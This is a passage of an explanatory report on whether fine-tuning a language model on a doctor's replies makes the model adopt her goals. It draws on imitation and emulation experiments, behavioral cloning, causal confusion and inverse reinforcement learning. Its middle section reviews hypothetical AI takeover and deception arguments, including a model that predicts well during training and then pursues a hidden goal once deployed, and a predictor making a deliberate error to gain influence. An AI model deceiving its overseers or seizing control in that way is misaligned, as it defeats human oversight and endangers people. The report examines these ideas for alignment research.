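Now the player has to choose between A and B. The imitator takes B because it has the higher score, which gives it a 20 percent chance of a trout. A one-step imitator also takes B, because the mentor used it last. For the emulator, A is worth 0.8 × 0.89, or about 0.71, and B about 0.27, so it takes A and has an 80 percent chance of a trout. The mentor took B twice only because A wasn't available. A doctor's records would be similarly misleading about her preferences if she prescribed her second choice all through a drug shortage.

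Levy and colleagues recruited 300 people and analyzed 226, after leaving out those who seemed to answer at random or kept failing the comprehension questions. On the diagnostic choices, people did what an emulator would do 62 percent of the time on average. Of the single strategies, emulation fit their choices best over the whole game, but a mixture fit better still:

$$P(a) = \omega\,P_{\text{em}}(a) + (1-\omega)\,P_{\text{im}}(a)$$

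*P*(*a*) is the probability that the player takes boat *a*, and ω is the weight on emulation. The best mixture combined emulation with one-step imitation, and its ω was about 0.64. The researchers suggest that people mostly worked out the mentor's goal, but copied the mentor's last move when their attention lapsed or the mentor's choice puzzled them.

The experiment was actually meant to test whether people infer goals more often when more is at stake, as they might if inferring a goal takes more work than copying, which it seems to. On "festival days" the fish were worth ten times as much, yet people emulated no more than on ordinary days. Levy and colleagues think the inference may have been so easy that people had little reason to avoid it.

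Their simulations bear more directly on fine-tuning. When the paying fish rarely changes, an imitator who keeps scores has time to learn which boats are good, and eventually makes the same correct choices as an emulator. So success in a stable world, like the one the doctor's held-back replies come from, is poor evidence of which strategy a learner used.

### What tips people toward one strategy

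The fishing game is a variant of a task from Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, which used slot machines instead of boats and colored tokens instead of fish. Thirty people played the earlier task in a brain scanner. The researchers then registered their models and predictions before repeating the study with thirty others.

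In both studies, the best preregistered model shifted between imitation and emulation according to how reliable each had recently been. It correctly predicted about 75 percent of choices by people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with about 71 percent for imitation alone and 68 percent for emulation alone. People leaned toward emulation when the paying token changed often and each machine clearly favored one color, and toward imitation when the paying token was stable and the machines' odds were so similar that a choice revealed little about what the player wanted.

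Brain activity in two regions, the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the left temporoparietal junction, rose and fell with the reliability of emulation in both studies. The signals that the researchers had linked to imitation in the first study did not reappear in the second. They then reanalyzed the data with the cruder one-step rule, which predicted choices slightly better in the second study and equally well in the first, and found a matching signal in both groups in an area involved in preparing movements. This analysis was post hoc, so it is weaker evidence than the emulation results. In a commentary on the work, *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang also warn that models built on such a tightly controlled game may not describe how people learn from each other elsewhere.

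A different game produced a different result, which is one reason to take that warning seriously. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), people chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which won points more often. Between choices, they sometimes saw which symbol another player picked, but not whether it won. In the best-fitting rule, seeing someone pick a symbol raised the value the learner assigned to it, much as winning with it would have, and the effect lasted for several later choices. A rule that inferred the other player's preferences fit less well. The result held in experiments with 24, 44 and 302 people, although learners largely ignored players who chose badly.

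The two games probably differ because of what the observer can do with an inferred goal. In the fishing game, a player who knows that the mentor wants trout can look up which boat catches trout. In the game with two symbols, the odds are unknown, so a player who knows which symbol the other player prefers would make the same choice as one who copies.

### Inferring a goal without adopting it

The player and the mentor in the fishing game want the same fish, so we can't tell from the player's choices whether the player only inferred the mentor's goal or also adopted it. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) separated inferring a goal from adopting it by using demonstrators whose tastes differed from the observer's.

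Each of 43 participants ranked ten foods and then watched two players choose between foods. One player had tastes similar to the participant's, and the other had very different tastes. The players were computer programs, but the participants believed they were people. Afterwards, every participant could rank the foods as each player would.

The participants then watched each player use three slot machines, which dispensed three of the foods with different odds. They saw which machine the player chose but never which food came out. On a third of the turns they chose a machine themselves, knowing that the researchers would later serve them a food from one of these choices.

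Participants picked the machine that was best for them about equally often after watching either player, even though copying the player with different tastes would have given them the food they liked least. They did make more mistakes among the other two machines after watching that player.

An imitator could do the opposite of someone with opposite tastes, so Collette and colleagues added a setting to their imitation model that allowed this. For almost every participant, the imitation model still fit worse than a model that first inferred what the machines contained and then applied the participant's own tastes. The difference showed mainly in choices of the middle machine. Doing the opposite swaps the ranks of the best and worst machines but doesn't change the middle one, while participants' choices varied with how much they liked their middle food.

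While participants watched, activity in their dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked how well the chosen machine suited the player's tastes, even when those tastes were very different from their own. Participants whose brain activity tracked the dissimilar player's tastes more closely also tended to choose better for themselves.

Collette and colleagues call what their participants did inverse reinforcement learning, which usually means inferring what a demonstrator likes. Here the participants already knew what the player liked and used that to infer what the machines held. They had inferred the players' preferences earlier, by watching them choose between foods. So they represented another person's goal accurately and used it to learn useful facts, but went on eating what they themselves liked. A model fine-tuned on the doctor's replies could similarly learn from her which drugs cause nausea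 and still not put comfort first in its own advice.

### Cloning as imitation, inverse reinforcement learning as emulation

Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, pair imitation in animals with behavioral cloning, a machine learning method. They think another such method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), could serve as a computational account of emulation.

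The match between imitation and cloning is close, even in the arithmetic. A language model gives every possible next token a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities *p*. If the doctor's recorded token is *a*, the fine-tuning loss pushes the scores in these directions, where *b* is any other token and η is the size of the step:

$$z(a) \leftarrow z(a) + \eta\,[1 - p(a)] \qquad\qquad z(b) \leftarrow z(b) - \eta\,p(b)$$

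As in the fishing game, training raises the score of the demonstrator's action and lowers the scores of the alternatives, without using any outcomes. But the fishing imitator keeps a separate number for each boat, while a language model calculates its scores from the whole message, using parameters shared across all messages. Training can change the scores only by changing those parameters, so making one reply more likely can also alter the model's replies to quite different messages. The trained model may therefore not behave like the fishing imitator, even though its training rule is also imitation.

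The match between emulation and IRL is looser. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) describes an IRL learner that alternates between inferring a reward function from the demonstrations and using trial and error to find a policy that scores well on that function. This resembles the emulator, who updates beliefs about the fish and then plans.

An ape at a puzzle box, however, already wants the food, so it comes away with no new goal. The fishing player likewise wants points throughout and loses interest in trout as soon as they stop earning points. In IRL, the practice step trains the learner to pursue whatever reward function the first step inferred, so adopting the goal is built into the procedure. Fine-tuning on a person's replies has no such step, and experiments on emulation don't test whether the model adopts the person's goals anyway.

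Language models also learn from different evidence than apes do. The ape sees the food come out, while the doctor's records contain what she wrote and usually nothing about whether the patient felt better or what the pharmacy charged. A model trained on those records can't copy her results unless patients write back and mention them.

Torabi and colleagues review methods for teaching robots from video, which shows what happened but not the commands the demonstrator gave. A learner that matches only how often the demonstrator was in each place can copy the wrong behavior. For example, two robots circling a ring-shaped track at the same speed in opposite directions visit the same places equally often, so the learner may go around the wrong way.

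A language model does have knowledge of medicine and of doctors' motives from pretraining. In the emulator's formulas, this knowledge can supply both *T*, the effects of each action, and the starting probability of each goal.

This could let a model work out a person's goal from far fewer examples than an ape or a robot would need. But the starting probabilities may also decide the answer. Suppose a model starts with a 70 percent probability that a doctor puts comfort first and a 30 percent probability that she puts low cost first. If every reply she wrote fits both goals, *L* is always 1 for both, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 70 to 30 even after several thousand replies. The model's estimate for this doctor would then be the same as its estimate for doctors in general. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but it has no better evidence than the same replies.

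### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also fail in a more basic way, by linking the demonstrator's action to something that only accompanies it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking so well that the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network never gets the signal to start braking. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to use the view through the windshield, and it learns to brake for pedestrians.

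*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the error in terms of seeing and setting. The probability that a driver is braking, given that we see the light on, is high. If we switch the light on ourselves, the probability that the driver brakes is no higher than usual:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake})$$

Cloning learns from the recordings. Once the clone is driving, its own actions set the light, so the connection in the recordings no longer holds.

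To test this, de Haan and colleagues displayed the expert's previous move as a small number on the screen of several video games. In Pong, a clone trained with the number predicted the expert's held-out moves better than one trained without it, but played worse. They found the same pattern in results that Wang and colleagues had published on driving in the video game GTA V. A clone given the car's recent path predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one without it. But the clone without it drove nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions and interventions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

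The clone that agreed better with held-back records was the worse driver, so judging a clone by that agreement can mislead. Extra information made the cloned drivers worse because they could only use it to find more correlations. Seeing into the clear box, by contrast, helped the chimpanzees drop a useless step, presumably because they understood something of how the box worked.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies copying the previous action as a common form of the problem, and a model of the doctor could easily learn to do this. Many patients write back, often quoting her last reply, and she rarely changes her mind, so the rule "recommend the drug that the thread already mentions" would predict her replies very well. In use, however, the earlier reply in the thread is the model's own, so if its first recommendation was wrong, the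 model would keep repeating it. Testing on held-back threads would not reveal this, because the earlier replies in those threads are the doctor's.

To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. With *n* inputs, this gives 2ⁿ candidate policies, some of which ignore the dashboard light. The researchers then ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree most. When no expert is available, they let candidates act and favor those that earn the most reward. Asking only about disagreements took far fewer questions than DAgger, which has the expert label whatever situations the learner gets into. The company could likewise ask the doctor about the cheap, badly tolerated drug instead of collecting another thousand ordinary replies.

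Fixing causal confusion doesn't require learning goals, though. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a method that discourages a clone from relying on any one object in the picture, without inferring what the expert wants. The method improved cloning in Atari games and simulated driving, and it even beat IRL methods that had a good deal of practice in the environment. A clone that brakes for pedestrians has found the right cause of the driver's braking, but it may still have no aim of keeping pedestrians safe. If a barrier already protected them, a driver with that aim wouldn't need to brake, but the clone might brake anyway.

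### Animal tests for fine-tuned models

The designs of the animal experiments carry over to language models better than their conclusions do. Each design separates things that appear together in ordinary records, such as an action and its result. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* describes a test in which chimpanzees could copy only the result. They saw a peanut float up a tube as someone poured in water from a bottle. They had no bottle, so to get their own peanut they had to find another way, such as spitting water into the tube.

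The five designs in the table are proposed adaptations for the model of the doctor. Each needs a comparison with the original model, before fine-tuning. They work best when her goal is one that the original model doesn't already favor.

| Test on animals or people | Version for a fine-tuned model (this report's own translation) | Result that would suggest more than copied behavior |
|---|---|---|
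| **Result only:** the observer sees the outcome but not the action that produced it | Fine-tune on notes of how the doctor's patients felt and what they paid, with her replies removed. Then ask for advice on new patients. | The advice would bring about similar outcomes, by means that the notes never mention. |
| **Clear box:** the observer can see that one step does nothing | Pick a step she always includes, such as asking for a kidney test. Send pairs of messages that differ only in whether the patient had that test yesterday. | The model drops the request only when the test is already done. Keeping it could be habit, or a rule the model has learned to follow for its own sake. |
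| **Failed attempt:** the demonstrator tries and doesn't succeed | Fine-tune on threads in which her suggestions fail to relieve a side effect and the thread ends there. Then present a similar patient. | The model suggests something that would relieve the side effect, instead of repeating the advice that failed. |
| **Changed constraint:** the demonstrator does the same thing with or without a choice | Fine-tune two copies on identical replies recommending drug B. In one set, the messages say that drug A is out of stock. Then offer both copies a choice of A and B. | The copy trained on the shortage recommends B less often than the other copy does. |
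| **Dissimilar observer:** the demonstrator and the observer want different things | Start with a model that favors low cost. Fine-tune it on a doctor who puts comfort first, including cases where the two conflict. In new kinds of cases, ask what she would advise, and separately what the model itself advises. | Correct predictions of her advice show that the model represents her goal. If its own advice also shifts toward comfort, that is evidence that it has begun to pursue it. |

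## Must a good imitator acquire the goals it imitates?

Training scores a model of the doctor only on how well it predicts her replies. But there is an argument that a good enough predictor will end up with her goals anyway, because her goals are part of what produced the replies. It has four premises:

1. A person's outputs come from planning toward goals.
2. The most compact accurate predictor of those outputs contains that planning.
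3. Training finds such a predictor.
4. A model that contains the planning pursues the goals itself.

If all four are true, the company can give a model the doctor's goals just by training it on enough of her replies. If only the last is false, a model could predict her replies perfectly and still have other goals, or none.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by the machine learning researcher David Krueger, gives a short version of the first three premises. He expected that training a flexible model to imitate human decisions would produce a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning. But he worried that, because the approximation wouldn't be exact, the model might plan toward something the person never wanted.

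### Do people plan what they write?

Some of what people do clearly comes from planning, as many choices in the fishing game did. Doctors also plan when they picture how two drugs would affect a patient and recommend the one with the better result.

But people also act from habit. The doctor may have compared the two drugs once, five years ago, and repeated her conclusion ever since. She would then have done the planning behind her replies years before she wrote them. If the price of the drug she recommends doubled, she might keep recommending it for months. Krueger wrote only that long-term planning is "arguably" a good model of how people decide. That model seems right for the replies in which the doctor faced something new, but those may be a small share of the total.

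### Is a planner the shortest good predictor?

Suppose the doctor's advice depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the patient. A table covering every combination needs 1,024 entries, and with twenty facts it needs more than a million. A predictor that already knows some pharmacology can instead use a single rule, which is to work out which drug would cause this patient less discomfort and recommend it.

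Statisticians make this kind of comparison by adding two lengths, measured in bits:

$$\text{total length} = \text{length}(M) - \log_2 P_M(D)$$

*M* is the predictor, *D* is the set of records, and *P*<sub>M</sub>(*D*) is the probability the predictor gives to those records. The second part is the fine-tuning loss, summed instead of averaged. A pretrained model already contains a lot of medical knowledge, so planning for comfort adds little to the first part. This is the strongest argument for expecting a compact predictor to contain the doctor's planning.

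But the same sum can favor a habit. The habit of saying "I'd start with the cheaper one" predicts the replies in the company's records as well as any plan does, and it is shorter. The sum favors a plan only when the cases vary so much that a model would need many separate habits to cover them.

Even when a model learns to plan, it may not plan the way the person does. Krueger's example is someone who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who wants only a limited amount of something. The model might infer the same kind of planning or the same goal, but without the limit. The doctor, for instance, may stop adjusting a treatment once the patient feels well enough. If her records end there, a model could learn to aim for as much comfort as possible and keep proposing changes to a patient who is already content.

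Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer a more extreme version of this worry. As they restate it, the model learns to "do this optimally" because that is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would", and the optimal way to do almost anything starts with taking control of humanity. They reply that a predictor has to account for all the data. A model in which people usually act like people, but act like perfect optimizers in a few special contexts, is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. The idea of optimal behavior would also fit the records badly, because nobody has ever behaved optimally in that sense.

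This answers the extreme version well, but it is less effective in the case of the doctor's missing limit, because a model that ignores the limit could fit every record she left. Krueger also allowed that small mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless, and that developers could choose kinds of model that can't easily represent planning.

Experiments also suggest that an accurate clone needn't contain what a planner uses. *pico-WAM* (2026) describes small models for simulated control that both choose actions and predict what will happen next. In one test, the researchers let only cloning, not prediction, shape a model's internal representation of the scene. A planner that searched for good actions using this representation then scored 44.3 percentage points lower. It was unclear whether the change affected the clone itself. In another comparison, the clone succeeded in 98.6 percent of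 trials and the best planner in 88.2 percent. These were secondary and exploratory analyses, and planning can add little when a clone succeeds almost every time. Still, the clone did very well without planning, so good performance alone isn't a sign that a model has learned to plan.

### Does training find the planner?

Cohen and Hutter give the best reason to think that a good imitator would acquire the goals it imitates. They argue that if a small change to a model would make it explain the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change. A model that is nearly right about how people plan should therefore become more accurate with more training.

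Their main argument that imitators are safe also relies on this. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and training strongly favors good imitation. Anyone who predicts such an outcome must therefore explain why the training would fail.

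One explanation is that training rewards good imitation only in the kinds of cases it covers. De Haan and colleagues trained a model to imitate driving, and it predicted held-out actions better than another model but drove worse. Training could also make a model entirely humanlike but give it a different goal from the person it imitates. Some doctors prioritize low cost and others prioritize comfort, so a model with either goal would pass for a doctor. Cohen and Hutter's argument is a reason to think an inhuman goal is less likely, but we can't use it to determine whether the model has the goal of the particular doctor it imitates.

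Robots provide a more direct test, because a robot that plans can recover from a slip by making a new plan. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloned robots often can't recover. Its method uses the demonstrations to learn a model of what each action leads to and a model of what counts as success. The robot uses both to plan its way to the expert's outcome, even after a mistake. Across a dozen tasks in which robots handle objects they see through a camera, this method consistently did better than clones trained on the same demonstrations. The method also learns from interacting with the environment, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but it suggests that cloning had left out much of the planning that the demonstrations could support.

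A pretrained language model has learned from far more varied material than those robots, so their failures are only weak evidence about it. It may already be able to plan when fine-tuning starts, in which case the doctor's replies need only steer it toward her goal, though her habit of using the phrase is still easier to learn.

### Optimizing because you imitate, or imitating because you optimize

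If a model does plan, its planning could serve different goals. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, distinguishes two possibilities. In one, the model optimizes, or searches for whatever scores best by some standard, because it imitates someone who does. For example, a model imitating a doctor would compare side effects because she does, and it would adopt her standard for comparing them.

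Alternatively, the optimization might come first and produce the imitation. Some process inside the model would have its own aim, perhaps accurate prediction, and would work out what the doctor will write because that serves its aim. It would use her concern for comfort only as information, much as the people in Collette and colleagues' experiment used the other player's tastes.

Christiano thinks existing language models look more like imitators that optimize because they imitate. It is much easier to get a model to solve a hard problem by having it imitate a person solving one than by setting up a situation in which it must solve the problem to predict what someone will do. He presumes models do some of both and doesn't think reasoning alone can settle how much of each.

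Critics expect the balance to shift toward processes with aims as imitation improves. A full description of a human brain is very long. A process that reasons about how evolution and upbringing shaped people might predict them with a shorter description, but such sophisticated reasoning may require the process to have aims, if only to decide what to think about. Christiano answers that nobody has worked out when the shift would happen. Each stronger model that still looks like an imitator is weak evidence that the shift will come later than the critics thought.

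Cohen and Hutter reply to several arguments about hidden aims of this kind. One, which goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, is that very good prediction requires choices about what to pay attention to, and those choices must serve a goal, namely accuracy. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so the part of the model that makes the choices would try to get it. Cohen and Hutter respond that this part has only ever affected a computation inside a machine. It would probably hold the simplest view of its own effects, which is that they end when the computation does, so it would have no reason to think it could influence the outside world.

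Another argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which was mainly about other kinds of training. In this argument, part of the model has an unrelated goal and knows that training would change it if it predicted badly. It predicts well until developers put the model to use, and then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this part would learn that training could change it. They also point out that its only useful job during training is to approve the output of whichever part does the imitating. Something simpler could do that job, so training should replace this part with it. They don't consider this second point conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the model.

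In 2016, Christiano himself suggested that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings in another world. These beings would reproduce human behavior faithfully, then make a deliberate error at a well-chosen moment to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that any such hypothesis has a simpler rival that explains the same data without the beings.

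Their case is probably weakest where it depends on what part of a model could know, since a language model's training text describes how people train and use language models. They anticipate something like this objection and answer that a detailed understanding of the Earth still doesn't include what would happen if one acted differently. Whoever is right, these arguments don't support the idea that imitation passes on the doctor's goals, because in each of them the imitation serves someone or something else.

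### Imitation and choosing by consequences

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, asks how an AI could do something impressive, such as run an innovative company for years. Random actions would never achieve this, and in his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he sees only two explanations that work in practice.

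An AI might be a consequentialist, meaning it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. Byrnes expects such systems to be ruthless by default, because they use any means available. An AI might instead predict what a skilled person would do and then do that. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from this kind of imitation, which they learn in pretraining, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't. He argues that an AI would need consequentialism to go far beyond what people already know.

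One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked for the argument that there are only two options. Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doesn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. He added that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. His reply gives a reason to doubt that there is a well-known third option, but it doesn't rule out a lesser-known one.

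One reader's candidate was a model that thinks about a problem for a long time, trains on its conclusions, and repeats the cycle. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up in the training data until the model's output turns to nonsense, but the reader thought a model might get good enough at questioning itself to correct them. Another reader pointed out that people learn a lot just by being surprised, which is neither imitation nor a search for the best outcome. Byrnes agrees that people learn beliefs this way, but says better predictions don't determine which action to choose.

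A different reply addresses the core of the four-premise argument. By imitating people, a model might learn to choose by consequences as they do, and also learn the social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless. The doctor considers what each drug will do to her patient, and a deep enough copy of her would do the same. That copy would be both an imitator and a consequentialist. The two labels are compatible because one describes how the model got its abilities and the other describes how it chooses.

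Byrnes agrees that language models capture deep knowledge and not just surface patterns, but he doubts that they capture the way people learn. His example is Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe as he is before and after that month, but Byrnes thinks it can't imitate his learning in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data. If he is right, a model might give the advice the doctor gives now but fail to revise it as she would when an unfamiliar kind of treatment appears.

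### The novelist and the murderer

A person, at least, can plan how to achieve a goal without pursuing it. For example, a novelist writing a murder mystery works out from the murderer's point of view that he has to move the body before the gardener arrives, and that he will then need an alibi. She does this planning without any wish to hurt anyone.

Cohen and Hutter give a similar reason to doubt that simulated planning would act on its own. They are answering another argument by Yudkowsky, from 2023, that anything able to simulate a person's reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability, and that the part with the ability will discover that controlling people is the best means to its ends. They reply that a planning routine must be given a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects, and that it then returns only a plan. If the plan for manufacturing computers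 is to send certain emails and make certain payments, no computers appear until someone carries it out.

Yudkowsky himself has used a comparison much like the novelist. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online material for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an actress who predicts how drunk people behave. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments wouldn't make her drunk, because drunkenness would make her thinking sloppy and she might confuse one drunk person with another.

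The comparison to an actress works well for drunkenness, because being drunk interferes with prediction. Wanting what a character wants needn't interfere, and it might even help. The actress also has to keep many people distinct, as a model does in pretraining. A model fine-tuned on one doctor has only her to predict, so taking on her goal would harm its predictions less.

Byrnes points out a further difference in a footnote. When a person predicts what someone else will say, she predicts sounds. To say the words herself, she has to send commands to her larynx, and her prediction doesn't automatically produce those commands. A pretrained language model predicts the next token, and the software simply outputs that token. If the software is connected to a pharmacy's ordering system, predicting that the doctor would order a drug amounts to ordering it. In Cohen and Hutter's example, someone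 still has to send the emails, but here the software carries out the predicted action itself.

If a machine carried out whatever the novelist wrote for her murderer, people would die, even though she wanted nobody dead. Cohen and Hutter discuss a case like this in reply to an idea in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story by taking over the world. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author wouldn't either, even with an internet connection. But this answer covers only feats that no human could plan, and plenty of authors know how a murderer might move a body.

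A model that accurately predicts what the doctor would do in new situations, and acts on those predictions, has a goal in the sense used so far, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting. In the blood-test case, a model imitating a thrifty doctor will change its advice because it predicts that she would.

The novelist still has a life apart from the murderer. She would stop writing once she learned about the machine, and his aims don't appear in her letters to the bank. A model that plays the doctor because a prompt asks it to may likewise drop the doctor's goal when the prompt changes. Fine-tuning makes this less likely, because the model then writes as the doctor without being asked to. On some accounts, including the persona selection model, any goals belong to the character the model enacts. The comparison with the novelist would then depend on whether the model has preferences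 of its own, separate from the character's.

### Looking for preferences inside the model

Researchers can examine this in a model's internal activity. If the preferences of a character the model plays were like notes on a murderer, we might expect them to be separate from whatever drives the model's own choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied how the two are related.

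They showed two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had them choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks ranged from math problems to requests for help with crimes. From the choices, the researchers calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more strongly the model prefers it. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the utility from the model's internal activity:

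$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b$$

*x* is a long list of numbers describing the activity at the end of the task's text, *w* gives each number a weight, and *b* is a constant. On tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the true utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers left out a whole topic, such as coding, and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

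A probe can pick up something that merely accompanies a preference, so they also tested whether *w* affects choices. They added a small multiple of *w* to Gemma's activity while it processed one task and subtracted it for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, depending on whether *w* was added or subtracted for that task. Using a random direction instead of *w* had no effect. The same methods didn't produce a comparable change in Qwen.

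The researchers had fitted this probe to each model's default character, a helpful assistant. They then prompted Gemma to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross. For all six, the probe predicted the character's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did, which it should not do if it could detect only the assistant's preferences. Kross tends to like what the assistant dislikes, so the assistant's utilities correlated with his at −0.15, but the probe's predictions correlated with his at +0.24. Probes fitted to any one of the seven characters also beat this baseline on each of the others.

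A test with 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests gave a similar result. The researchers wrote compliant answers into the conversation and compared the probe's scores. On average, the harmful version scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless one for the assistant, but 1.15 points higher for Kross. A probe on a separate model that only encodes text didn't show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain it. But the reversal was clean only in Gemma; in Qwen, the difference shrank toward zero.

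Pushing along *w* also moved the chance that the characters picked the favored task from about 5 to about 95 percent on average. So when Gemma plays Kross, his preferences seem to depend partly on the same internal direction that drives the assistant's choices. This differs from a novelist who keeps the murderer's wishes as information about someone else. The researchers also found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath all the characters. The assistant's preferences weren't especially prominent in the probes' errors, and the mathematician's showed up slightly more.

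The overlap is only partial, though, with a low correlation of 0.24, and choosing between tasks is very different from pursuing an outcome in the world. A closer test of the comparison with the novelist would ask the assistant to predict Kross's choices without playing him. If the probe's scores then followed the assistant's preferences rather than Kross's, the model would be separating prediction from preference, as the novelist does.

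Results for fine-tuned characters conflict. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, loving or malicious, among other characters. The probe beat the baseline for all eleven. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, probes barely transferred between the assistant and the sadist. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78 percent of pairs, so the training had clearly changed its choices. The assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's preferences. The sadist's probe scored 0.71 on the sadist's own preferences but only +0.05 on the assistant's.

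The two experiments used different models, characters and training data, so the cause of the conflict is unknown. The researchers suggest that a small model may have to represent all its characters' preferences in a shared space, while a large one can keep them separate. If that is right, a probe fitted to a large model before fine-tuning could miss the doctor's goals even when those goals drive the fine-tuned model's choices.

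## Why behavior alone does not determine goals

A fine-tuned model can take on a person's goal only if something distinguishes that goal from others that would explain the same records of behavior. Researchers who study inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have worked out how far behavior alone can distinguish between goals. Their results concern what the records contain, so they limit any learner that has only those records, whether it infers rewards or clones actions.

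### From perfect choices to noisy ones

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding a reward function from a policy that is assumed to be the best one. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward function to the best policy. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state, such as being at home or at work. The environment's dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

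Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is equally good under it. They therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the rest. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains one that favors rewards that differ from zero in only a few states. For some purposes, the choice hardly matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

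Real people don't always choose the best action. Later versions of IRL often assume that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, which is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of what follows. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

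Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s. They think each choice is best for the person at that moment and looks random only because the observer can't see everything the person is considering (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). IRL researchers usually get the formula by giving the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts predict the same records, so behavior alone doesn't even determine why people are inconsistent.

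Suppose a man decides every morning whether to cycle to a café or stay home, and he cycles on 88 percent of mornings. With two options, the formula reduces to a statement about the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2 = \beta\,[\,Q(\text{cycle}) - Q(\text{stay})\,]$$

If we treat each morning as a single choice with no later consequences, the difference in value is just a difference in reward. At least three explanations fit:

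| Reward gap in favor of cycling | Rationality β | What the man is like |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | He prefers cycling and chooses rather noisily |
| 1 | 2 | He prefers cycling half as much and chooses more consistently |
| −2 | −1 | He prefers staying home and usually does what he likes less |

Observing more mornings would make the 88 percent estimate more precise, but would not favor any row over the others. He wants the same thing in the first two rows, which differ only in how much he would give up for it. The last row reverses his preference. His mornings don't rule it out, and we dismiss it because we already know that people aren't like that.

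### Coffee or cycling

Suppose we somehow know that β is 1. We still can't tell whether the man cycles because he wants coffee or because he enjoys the ride. Let staying home be worth 0, let γ be 0.8, and let drinking coffee be the only thing he can do at the café.

| | Reward for the ride | Reward for the coffee | How often he cycles when the café is open | How often he cycles when he knows it is closed |
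|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants coffee | 0 | 2.5 | 88% | 50% |
| He enjoys the ride | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

Suppose a man cycles to a café. If he wants coffee, cycling is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If he enjoys the ride, it is worth 2 immediately. He behaves the same way in both cases as long as the café stays open.

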